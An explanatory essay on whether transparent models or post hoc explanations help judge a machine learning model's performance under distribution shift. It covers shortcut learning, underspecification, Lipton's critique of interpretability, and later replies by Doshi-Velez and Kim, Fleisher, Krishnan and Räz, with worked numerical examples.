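# Transparency versus post hoc explanation as ways of judging whether a machine learning model will generalise to new settings

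## Why can a good test score mislead about a new setting?

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer fits to examples, rather than one that a person writes by hand. For example, a model for reading chest X-rays is trained on thousands of images that doctors have labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model generalises if it also answers correctly on images it did not train on. People usually also want it to work in places and periods that the examples didn't come from, such as another hospital or next year.

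An ordinary test score doesn't settle whether a model will generalise to a new setting, so researchers disagree about how to judge this before the model goes into use. Some favour transparent models, whose working a person can understand from their structure, parts or training procedure. Others think a post hoc explanation can serve the purpose. This is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, and it need not describe how the model computes its answers. A third group thinks neither can replace trying the model out in the new setting.

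### What the test score measures

Developers normally shuffle their labelled examples and split them at random. One part trains the model and the rest, the held-out part, tests it. Since only chance decides where each example lands, both parts come from the same source in the same way. Data of this kind are in-distribution. If P stands for the probability distribution that produces pairs of an input x and a label y, the test estimates the average error of the model f over P:

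R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The estimate is a good one. With 1,000 held-out cases and a true accuracy of 90%, its standard error is just under one percentage point.

Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs from P. A sample from P can't establish the average error on such data with certainty unless something connects the two sources. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier that was perfect before the swap is then wrong every time, and the pictures don't reveal the change. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes testing from deployment for this reason. A random split generally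 gives the training and test data the same distribution, but there is no guarantee that deployment data will share it.

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. The textbook sorts it by which part of the distribution moves:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, while the relation between input and label stays put. A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs now has to sort cartoons.
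- In label shift the frequency of the labels changes, while each class looks as it always did. Flu causes the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people with a cough have it.
- In concept shift the relation itself changes. The same fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another.

Real cases can be less obvious. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or physical activity, and it would have scored just as well on a test set drawn at random from the same samples.

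### Two hospitals

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models diagnose the same disease from scans at two hospitals, where half the patients are ill. Model A uses a clinical sign, while Model B uses a tag that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. The first hospital happens to send most of its sick patients to one scanner, and the second assigns scanners without regard to illness.

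| Model | What it uses | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinical sign | 80% | 80% |
| B | Scanner tag | 95% | 50% |

A developer who tests on 1,000 held-out patients from the first hospital sees about 800 right answers from A and 950 from B, and picks B. But at the second hospital, B is right only about half the time. A bigger test at the first hospital would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Adding patients from the second hospital changes the choice only if they make up more than a third of the test set. If their share is q, B scores 0.95 − 0.45q, which stays above A's 0.80 until q reaches one third.

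Giving one model both cues does not help either. Suppose the sign and the tag err independently of each other. A cue that is right with probability p then has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.4 for the sign and 2.9 for the tag. The tag outweighs the sign whenever they disagree, so the most accurate rule at the first hospital is to ignore the sign. Training that finds this rule produces Model B.

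*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital system alone reached 0.861 on the combined held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A network trained to recognise the hospital system did so for more than 99.9% of the images from those two systems.

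To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in how the cases were divided between the two systems. A roughly tenfold difference in rates raised the internal score above that of a balanced set, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. However, networks trained on one system alone did about as well in Indiana as in their own system. Performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons, and the internal score did not predict which three.

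### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature, like the scanner tag, that predicts the answer in the training data but not in settings where the model is meant to work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term, using it to group problems that researchers had long discussed separately, as dataset bias or as the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

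Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, go by size (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three would score perfectly on any test set with the same layout. The network learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers placed the objects elsewhere. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the image, could not have taken this shortcut. So a model's structure can rule out a shortcut, at least when the designer knows which one to block.

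*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a second way a good test score can mislead. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models with equally good test scores, and this matters when those models behave differently in new settings. In the two-hospital example, the best-scoring model has to use the tag, so every successful training run produces a model that fails in the same way. But if the tag were only 80% accurate at the first hospital, models A and B would tie, and chance details such as the random numbers that start the training might determine which one the developer gets.

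The researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's standard score poorly predicted its score on the pixelated images. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs could not fully explain the difference.

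A good test score can mislead even when a model is simple and transparent. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure in the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, and each score used a different selection. All the scores did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. Their performance varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The coefficients of a linear score are easy to read, but they don't show which of several closely correlated variants is the causal one.

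An epidemic model from the same paper provides a contrast. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. The number of infected people I changes at the rate β(S/N)I − I/D, where S of the N people are still susceptible. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can therefore determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 days and β = 0.35 with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early weeks equally well, but infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first case and about 58% in the second. A reader of the equations can see in advance exactly what the early data leave undetermined, which nobody can do by looking at the millions of weights in an image classifier.

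### Whether current models still have the problem

Much of this evidence comes from neural networks that are small by 2026 standards. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models for shortcuts. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers deleted every noun, which should make many items unanswerable, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. On MNLI, an older benchmark with known giveaways such as negation in the contradictory sentences, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of it. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool earlier models, they kept 14% to 29%.

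The models might have memorised the older benchmark, so the researchers collected 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on new items in the MNLI style than on new items without the giveaways, and the advantage reversed when the deletion removed the small function words that carry the giveaways. This is good evidence that the shortcuts still exist and that current models can use them. It is weaker evidence about what the models do with intact sentences, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves think the results are more informative about the benchmark than about the models. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI (38% against 43%). That is a single model tested on 400 items per task, but many of the strongest systems now reason before answering, so the exception may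 matter.

In a recent medical imaging study, the choice of test changed the choice of model. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) compared a neural network with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 460 liver scans from three scanners. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable when all three scanners contributed training data, but the forest was clearly worse at ordering patients by severity when tested on a scanner that had contributed none. The comparison is not quite fair to the forest, because data from one of the scanners had been used to guide the network's earlier development.

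The same audit revealed a software error that had left the liver image empty in 115 of the 460 examinations. The forest's AUC for cirrhosis on one scanner was a respectable 0.726 when the training data included every scanner, but 0.171, far worse than guessing, when that scanner was left out. The researchers looked for a fault only because of this gap.

The random seed can still affect how a model generalises. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which training runs that differ only in their seed fall into distinct groups, each with its own way of generalising and its own internal mechanism.

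### What inspection and explanation promise

A developer who has data only from the first hospital would want to know that Model B depends on the tag. Transparency could show this directly. If the model is a short scoring formula, the developer can read its weights, which are 1.4 for the sign and 2.9 for the tag. Transparency has other senses too, and the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton distinguished understanding a whole model from understanding its parts or its training algorithm.

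A post hoc explanation is meant to show the same thing when the model is too large to read. The most common kind, feature attribution, scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For an X-ray, the scores form a heat map, which for Model B should highlight the corner with the tag. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the situation such methods are meant for, in which an engineer receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. Whether the heat map helps her depends first on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes.

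The engineer needs to find out whether the network relies on information about the hospital, not just whether it contains that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) draws this distinction for large medical models, and the liver audit supports it. Every representation that Pritha and colleagues tested encoded the scanner, but the strength of that encoding did not predict how well the model transferred.

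Both methods also depend on knowledge from outside the model. Weights and heat maps can show that B uses the tag, but not how the second hospital assigns its scanners, which somebody has to know or guess. Once inspection has shown what a model uses, someone must still judge whether that feature will predict the outcome in the new setting. A radiologist may well be able to judge this for a scanner tag, but may not for a faint texture in the image.

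### Performing better and being easier to judge

Arguments about transparency often confuse whether a kind of model performs better in new settings with whether people can better predict how it will perform there. The first question is about the model's accuracy in the new setting, and the second is about how close a forecast made beforehand comes to that accuracy.

Predicting how a model will perform in a new setting is different from the model performing well there. Suppose a radiologist reads Model B's weights, knows how the second hospital assigns its scanners, and correctly forecasts an accuracy of 50%. The model is still useless at that hospital. An opaque Model C might score 90% at the first hospital and 88% at the second, even though nobody had good grounds beforehand for saying it would do well there.

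Judging a model well can help developers improve it. A developer who spots the tag can crop it out of the images and retrain, and the new model may do better at the second hospital. That improvement would come from the repair, so it does not show that transparent models generalise better when nobody repairs them. Researchers can test whether they do by comparing the accuracy of transparent and opaque models at a new hospital. Testing whether transparency or explanations help people judge a model requires a different experiment, in which people record forecasts of its performance before seeing the results, both with and without access to the model's structure or an explanation of it. Researchers can then count how often the extra information made the forecast better.

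## What did Lipton argue about interpretability?

Many researchers call linear models interpretable, because anyone can read a short formula, and call neural networks black boxes. Zachary Lipton challenged this distinction in 2015. He later argued more broadly that researchers use the word "interpretability" without agreeing on what it means.

Lipton developed the argument over three years. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay on the website KDnuggets, mainly contrasted linear models with neural networks. A workshop paper in 2016 added a survey of what researchers want from interpretability and what they present as interpretability. ACM Queue published a revised version, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), and Communications of the ACM reprinted it that October. The revised version is more critical of post hoc explanations than the workshop paper was.

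### Why a test score leaves people asking for more

The 2015 essay begins with a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can measure the accuracy of this model, or of a neural network that does the same job, without looking inside it. People who know both accuracies still call one model interpretable and the other not, so Lipton concluded that interpretability must be something other than accuracy.

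Later versions of Lipton's paper infer that people who ask for interpretations must want something the usual scores don't measure. Scores such as accuracy and AUC need only a model's predictions and the true labels, yet a hospital that has both may still ask for an interpretation. Lipton traces this demand to a mismatch between what the test measures and what matters when the model is in use. An employer wants a hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a computer to maximise. A mismatch can also arise when the data differ from what the model will meet in use. If the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs, a classifier can label everything orange a basketball and still score well on held-out images from that set.

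This inference shows that people want something more, but not that looking inside the model will provide it. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, illustrated this with automated lending. If people demand that the lender's model understand what a loan is, no explanation technique can help, because a model that only maps inputs to outputs has no such understanding to reveal.

The inference also needs care when the missing objective is good performance in a new setting. Suppose Q is the distribution of patients at a second hospital, which wants to know R_Q(f), the model's average error over Q. Calculating this also takes only predictions and labels, so a hospital with enough labelled cases from Q would not need an interpretation for this purpose. The demand for one makes sense when someone has to decide before those labels exist. Ethics is different, since no quantity of diagnoses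 or repayment records would settle whether a decision was ethical.

### Five aims under one word

Lipton found that researchers gave five main reasons for wanting interpretable models: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, high enough accuracy should justify it without any interpretation. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, whether or not the feeling is useful, or being willing to hand over control. Someone handing over control should care which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it errs only where people also err, they lose nothing by relying on it, but if it fails on cases people find easy, they should keep supervising it.

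Some researchers hope to find causes by looking at the associations a model has learned, since an association can point to a cause, as the one between smoking and lung cancer did. An unobserved third factor can produce the same association, so Lipton treats interpretation as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test. Informativeness means helping a person make a decision, for example by showing a doctor similar past cases. Fairness matters when a model is used to predict which prisoners will reoffend, and a high AUC offers little assurance that the model does not discriminate by race.

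One technique can serve some of these aims and fail the others. A list of similar cases, for example, may help a doctor without revealing any causes. Readers therefore learn very little from a paper that calls its model interpretable without specifying for what purpose or in what sense. Lipton writes that such claims have "a quasi-scientific character".

### Transferability

Transferability is the aim that concerns new settings. Lipton contrasts the usual way of testing a model with people's ability to apply their skills in unfamiliar situations, and he describes several ways a model's situation can change. Sometimes the world changes by itself. For example, a product recommender for an online shop soon has to handle new products and new tastes.

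Using a model can also change the setting it is used in. Lipton's example is a pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death, probably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less, the prediction would stop being true. *Performative Prediction* (2020) later formalised such cases by making the data distribution a function D(f) of the model in use. The error that matters is then E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D(f). Reading a transparent model reveals f but not D, which depends on how doctors, drivers or borrowers respond to the model.

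People may also change the inputs on purpose. Researchers had found that they could make image classifiers fail by altering pictures in ways a human viewer could not see. Lipton notes that this is not overfitting in the classical sense, because the same classifiers do well on ordinary held-out images. Their training data had not included images altered in this way.

### The credit score

Lipton's main example of manipulation is a model that anyone could read. FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. But borrowers can change several of the features at will. For example, in an illustrative scorecard from FICO's 2018 white paper, *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*, a borrower who owes $3,000 on cards with a total limit of $5,000 is using 60% of the limit,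 which earns 25 points. If the lender raises the limit to $10,000, the same debt is 30% of the limit and earns 45 points.

Whether this damages the score depends on whether borrowers' ability to pay also changes. In 2016 Lipton wrote that such strategies do not fundamentally change a person's ability to pay a debt, and in 2018 that they may. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. A borrower is gaming if their response to the model changes the prediction but not the outcome, and improving if it makes the outcome better. For example, a borrower who pays off debt may become a safer customer. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies a version of this case that amounts to a covariate shift, in which the distribution of features changes but their relation to outcomes does not. Gaming changes that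 relation, so after enough of it, a score of 700 no longer indicates the same chance of repayment as it did in the training data.

Authorised-user accounts provide evidence of this. An authorised user may spend on someone else's credit card without owing the debt, and the card's whole history then appears in the user's own credit file. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes companies that began in 2007 to sell authorised-user status to strangers, who never received a card. The researchers simulated the effect with a credit model built at the Federal Reserve and found potentially large gains for people with thin or short credit histories. FICO responded by giving these accounts less weight.

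Money (2026) describes a study of 16 years of credit records by a team from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Young adults whose relatives had added them to their cards gained about 30 points on their credit scores. They were then 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had reached the same score without such help, so the score slightly overstated their reliability. Some families surely add a child for reasons unrelated to credit scores. The finding fits Lipton's cautious statement that gaming "may invalidate" a score's predictive power, but it would not support a claim that gaming had made the score useless.

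A reader of the scorecard could see that a long credit history earns points, but could not have predicted the trade in authorised users from the scorecard alone. They would also have needed to know that American lenders generally reported these users to credit bureaus without saying which were spouses, a practice that grew out of a 1970s rule meant to help married women build a credit record.

Hiding the formula is also a weak defence against gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that people often cite gaming as a reason to keep scoring rules secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy leads people to try to learn the rule and game it anyway, and cites the plentiful online advice on raising credit scores, even though the scoring formula is secret.

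### Three forms of transparency

Lipton divides the things researchers call interpretable into transparency and post hoc explanation, and he distinguishes three forms of transparency.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. In practice, they should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, though he admits that "reasonable" is subjective. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints, so a person could easily follow one case through a tree that is too large to take in as a whole. Simulatability lets a person work out what the model will predict for any patient at a new hospital, but not whether the prediction will be right, because that also depends on the patients.

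Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is the most promising form of transparency for judging a new setting, because a reader can consider whether each feature will still predict the outcome there. However, a weight's meaning depends on which other features are in the model. The diabetes model in the 2015 essay might give sugar intake a large weight, but a much smaller one if blood glucose, a better predictor, were added.

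Lipton's sharpest case is flu vaccination. Its weight in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how this happens. Suppose the vaccine halves everyone's risk, older people start with a much higher risk, and most of them get vaccinated:

| | Older people with flu | Younger people with flu | Everyone with flu |
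|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 80 of 800 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 82 of 900 (9.1%) |
| Unvaccinated | 40 of 200 (20%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 76 of 1,100 (6.9%) |

A logistic regression that uses vaccination alone gives it a weight of about +0.3, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding age changes the weight to about −0.8. Both models describe their data correctly, but they behave differently elsewhere. In a region that vaccinates half of each age group, 6% of vaccinated and 12% of unvaccinated people would catch flu. The model without age would still predict 9.1% and 6.9%, ranking the two groups the wrong way round, while the model with age would stay close to the true rates.

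Being able to read the weight of +0.3 is an advantage, because a doctor who saw it would be suspicious. But the doctor would be suspicious because they know about vaccines. A positive weight on an unfamiliar protein would not seem suspicious, and a weight with the expected sign could still be wrong because some other feature is missing.

Medical data contain milder versions of the same effect, in which adjustment shrinks or removes an association without clearly reversing it. In *Association of Influenza Vaccination and Prognosis in Patients Testing Positive to SARS-COV-2*, a study of Italians with COVID-19, people vaccinated against flu had 2.36 times the risk of death of people who were not. After adjustment for age and sex, the ratio was 1.06. In *Influenza Infection, Newly Diagnosed Atrial Fibrillation, and One-Year Mortality in Hospitalized Adults*, flu vaccination appeared to raise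 the rate of a heart rhythm disorder by 68%, but the excess disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on unseen data. Lipton thinks this might give some confidence in a system that retrains itself as new data arrive. Nobody could offer the same guarantee for neural networks. Having a single solution also removes one source of uncertainty, the random seed, which made otherwise identical image classifiers differ so much on pixelated images.

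The guarantee covers the fit to whatever data the procedure receives. Given the first hospital's records from the earlier example, a provably reliable procedure will put most of the weight on the scanner tag. In 2017 Lipton complained that people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems common to all supervised learning. He noted that linear models also fail to separate essential from spurious correlations.

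### Four forms of post hoc explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* covers four kinds of post hoc explanation. Lipton did not assess each of them as a guide to new settings, but his descriptions suggest what each could contribute:

| Form | Example | What it could suggest about unfamiliar data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A second model puts a game-playing program's strategy into words | Which features to check in the new setting | Whether the stated reason played any part in the decision |
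| Visualisation | Researchers alter a picture to excite chosen units of a network | What patterns the network picked up in training | Whether it will rely on those patterns there |
| Local explanation | A heat map marks the pixels that most affect one output | How the output responds to small changes in that input | How it responds to inputs further away |
| Example | A tumour model points to past tumours that it treats as similar | Whether a new case has close precedents | Whether the similarity lies in the disease or in something like the scanner |

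In the game-playing example, researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so it could learn to sound like a player without describing what the program did. The 2018 version adds the broader complaint that researchers discuss the form and appeal of text and picture explanations but have no rigorous standard for when one is correct, and that some just ask people which they prefer.

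Visualisations can still reveal facts about a network's training that a test score would not show. When researchers enhanced the activity of certain units in one image network, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals.

Local explanations have a more mathematical limit. A heat map often comes from the gradient, which describes how the output changes when the input moves a very small distance δ:

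f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

Moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, and an X-ray from another hospital differs in far more than one pixel. LIME, a popular alternative, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around one input. In 2018, Lipton questioned what this adds to a noisy estimate of the gradient when the network already has a gradient, and asked who can say which of the method's settings are correct.

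Lipton and Chai take the objection further in *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from 2023. They point out that the only thing to say about a model at one exact input x is its output f(x). Any further claim must be about other inputs, and someone must choose which ones. This choice matters for distribution shift because a method that compares an X-ray with slightly blurred copies of itself uses inputs that may look nothing like the next hospital's images.

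### Lipton's conclusions

Lipton first concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. They do better on algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with a million features is not simulatable, and one that depends on heavily processed features is not decomposable. Neural networks often work on raw inputs that people recognise, such as pixels or words. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites Lipton's own work on clinical records, in which linear models came close to a neural network's performance only after processing that made their features hard to understand.

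Lipton also concludes that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should define the term. They can demonstrate a form of transparency directly, but for a post hoc explanation they should state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it. By that standard, someone who recommends heat maps for spotting models that will fail at a new hospital should provide evidence that heat maps identify such models.

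Lipton also warns that choosing a transparent model may mean giving up performance. A developer might win doctors' trust with a simple model but give their patients worse care than a stronger model would have provided. The loss is not always large. On FICO's own test data, a model built from thousands of decision trees reached an AUC of 0.905, against 0.901 for the company's readable scorecards, though FICO sells scorecards and so has an interest in a small gap. In the same paper, FICO warns that opaque models extrapolate unreliably, and gives the example of four that agree on the training data but diverge on riskier applicants. It does not show how a scorecard performs on those applicants, so the example cannot establish that readable models transfer better.

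Post hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers tune them to please people. Lipton compares them to the reasons given by admissions officers who cite an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender.

Lipton also makes a case for post hoc explanation. People have none of the three forms of transparency, since nobody can inspect how a doctor reaches a diagnosis. If human decisions are interpretable at all, it is because people can explain them afterwards. Another advantage Lipton sees is that developers can apply post hoc methods to an opaque model without reducing its accuracy.

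Lipton noted in 2017 that the comparison with people has limits. A researcher can explain why she submitted a paper by describing what she expected to happen as a result. Her explanation may be incomplete or even dishonest, but it draws on knowledge of how the world works, which a linear model's weights do not contain. This difference matters in a new setting, because a person can say which of her assumptions would have to hold there and somebody else can check them.

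### Is the goal ill-defined, or only ambiguous?

Lipton suggests that either everyone agrees on what interpretability means but nobody has written it down, or the term is ill-defined. A third possibility is that the word has several clear meanings and authors don't say which one they intend. That kind of ambiguity is a fault in the writing and doesn't show that anything is wrong with the goals.

A later paper by Lipton supports this reading. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call interpretability a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs many meanings together. They also apply the term to generalisation, which can mean going from training data to test data or from one population to another. Confusing the two leads people to overestimate what current systems can do. Few would conclude that generalisation is an ill-defined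 goal, since researchers only have to say which kind they mean. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that suitcase words can be useful as names for an aspiration, but object to them in technical arguments.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) still reports that "interpretability" can have many different meanings. The stronger charge would be justified if a meaning stayed unclear even after someone had specified it, because nobody could say what would count as success. Transparency mostly avoids this problem. A developer could call a model simulatable if most trained readers can reproduce its outputs within ten minutes. That limit is arbitrary but usable, and Lipton himself thinks that human cognition restricts disagreement about the limit to a few orders of magnitude. Algorithmic transparency can often be proved. Post hoc explanation did much worse in 2018, because its users had no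 agreed standard of correctness.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states this weakness more precisely. Several incompatible explanations may fit a system's observed behaviour equally well, yet differ by any amount on unseen data. Suppose the clinical sign and the scanner tag agree in every scan a developer examines. "The model uses the sign" and "the model uses the tag" then both fit all the outputs, and they predict different outputs only for patients in whom the two cues conflict. The paper adds that researchers have not yet formalised interpretability as a problem of statistical inference, which would let them ask whether the data support only one explanation.

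Researchers can define transferability, at least, precisely without settling what "interpretable" means, by asking how well people forecast R_Q(f). Lipton's argument is conceptual and does not test such forecasts, so it gives no reason to expect better forecasts from transparency than from post hoc explanation, or the reverse.

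## How have others answered the charge that the goal is ill-defined?

Several researchers and philosophers have tried to give "interpretability" a usable meaning, and at least one has proposed dropping it as a goal. Others have left the definition open and asked whether an interpretation leads to predictions that could turn out false. These replies differ in how much they help someone who has to judge a model before it is used in a new setting.

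### Defining it by the task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They concede that explanation has no formal definition, so they focus mostly on measurement.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty, such as the noise in an estimate from a small sample, which a statistician can calculate. A danger that nobody listed distorts the result by an unknown amount. The scanner tag from the two-hospital example is a case of incompleteness, because a bigger test at the first hospital would not reveal the danger. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where mistakes have minor consequences, or where a system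 has been studied and used long enough to be trusted.

They propose three ways to measure how good an explanation is:

- In an application-grounded test, experts do the real job with the explanation in hand. Doctors might diagnose patients, and researchers would compare the results with those of doctors who received explanations written by people.
- In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simpler task. One such task is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output.
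- A functionally grounded test involves no people. A formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The best argument for this approach is that it allows comparisons that a definition alone would not. For example, one model might use only a few features, and another might compare each case with a few typical examples. An experiment can show which model is easier to understand when counting features and examples can't.

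The cheapest tests are useful only to the extent that their results relate to performance on real tasks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list establishing that link as an open problem. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. A computer could search this table for the factors that make explanations useful. They admit that filling it would be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

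Forward simulation has the same limit as Lipton's simulatability as a guide to new settings, because people score well for predicting the model's output even when that output is wrong.

### Many definitions or one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion". This makes sense because a lender and a radiologist need to understand different things about a model. But separate definitions make results hard to compare across fields, and researchers in a field could choose a definition that their favourite models already meet.

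Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines interpretability in terms of a single concept, understanding. A model is interpretable for a particular person if that person can understand it well enough. For Fleisher, someone understands why a model rejected a loan if they accept an explanation that describes the relevant causes and can use it, for instance to work out what would have changed the decision. A developer and a rejected applicant may need different explanations, but both are seeking understanding.

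Fleisher uses this account to defend post hoc explanation. Critics regard such explanations as rationalisations because the explaining model, such as LIME's linear model, works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but replies that scientists often gain understanding from models that are partly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, yet learning it improves a student's understanding of gases. Similarly, by leaving out much of the network's detail, a LIME model may show what drove a decision.

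The comparison with gases also shows a weakness in this defence. Physicists know when the gas law fails and can calculate by how much. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the more accurate van der Waals equation at a volume of 24 litres, and about 11% higher at one litre. Fleisher notes that explanation models are less faithful outside a specific domain, but a radiologist has no similar equation for calculating how faithful a LIME explanation from one hospital remains at another.

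Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, warns that replacing "interpretability" with "grasping" leaves the problem unsolved unless someone supplies practical criteria for grasping. Fleisher does describe abilities that a researcher could test, but how much understanding is enough remains a separate decision for each use.

### Dropping the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning, but questions whether this matters. People usually want an interpretation in order to do something else, such as justify a decision or avoid discrimination, and they may be able to do that without one. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, can compare the model's errors across groups of applicants. Krishnan complains that people mistake interpretability, which is one possible solution, for the problem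 itself, and so overlook other solutions.

This argument works well for performance in new settings, because people can state the aim without mentioning interpretability. The second hospital could measure R_Q(f) directly once it had labelled enough cases.

Until the hospital has labelled some cases, however, it has no such substitute. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also starts from purposes, and argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes: ensuring that models generalise and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. So even someone who follows Krishnan in caring only about purposes may have reason to look inside a model, if doing so improves forecasts made before the hospital has labelled any cases. Scientific knowledge is a harder case for Krishnan because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, a scientist may want an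 explanation because it can become knowledge, and an accuracy figure would not replace it.

### What simple models have in common

Most of this debate concerns neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Räz instead examines four kinds of model that statisticians already consider interpretable and asks what makes them so. He limits the question to how well people understand the whole function that turns inputs into predictions.

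A linear model has the form

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding one unit to an input changes the output by the same amount everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and gives one fixed answer cᵢ in each:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where I is 1 if x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The answer in one region reveals nothing about the answer in the next. A reader has to look at the whole tree first, to see how it divides the inputs, and then look up the values. Small trees are easy to understand even though they generally lack the mathematical properties that make linear models easy, so Räz concludes that no such property can define interpretability.

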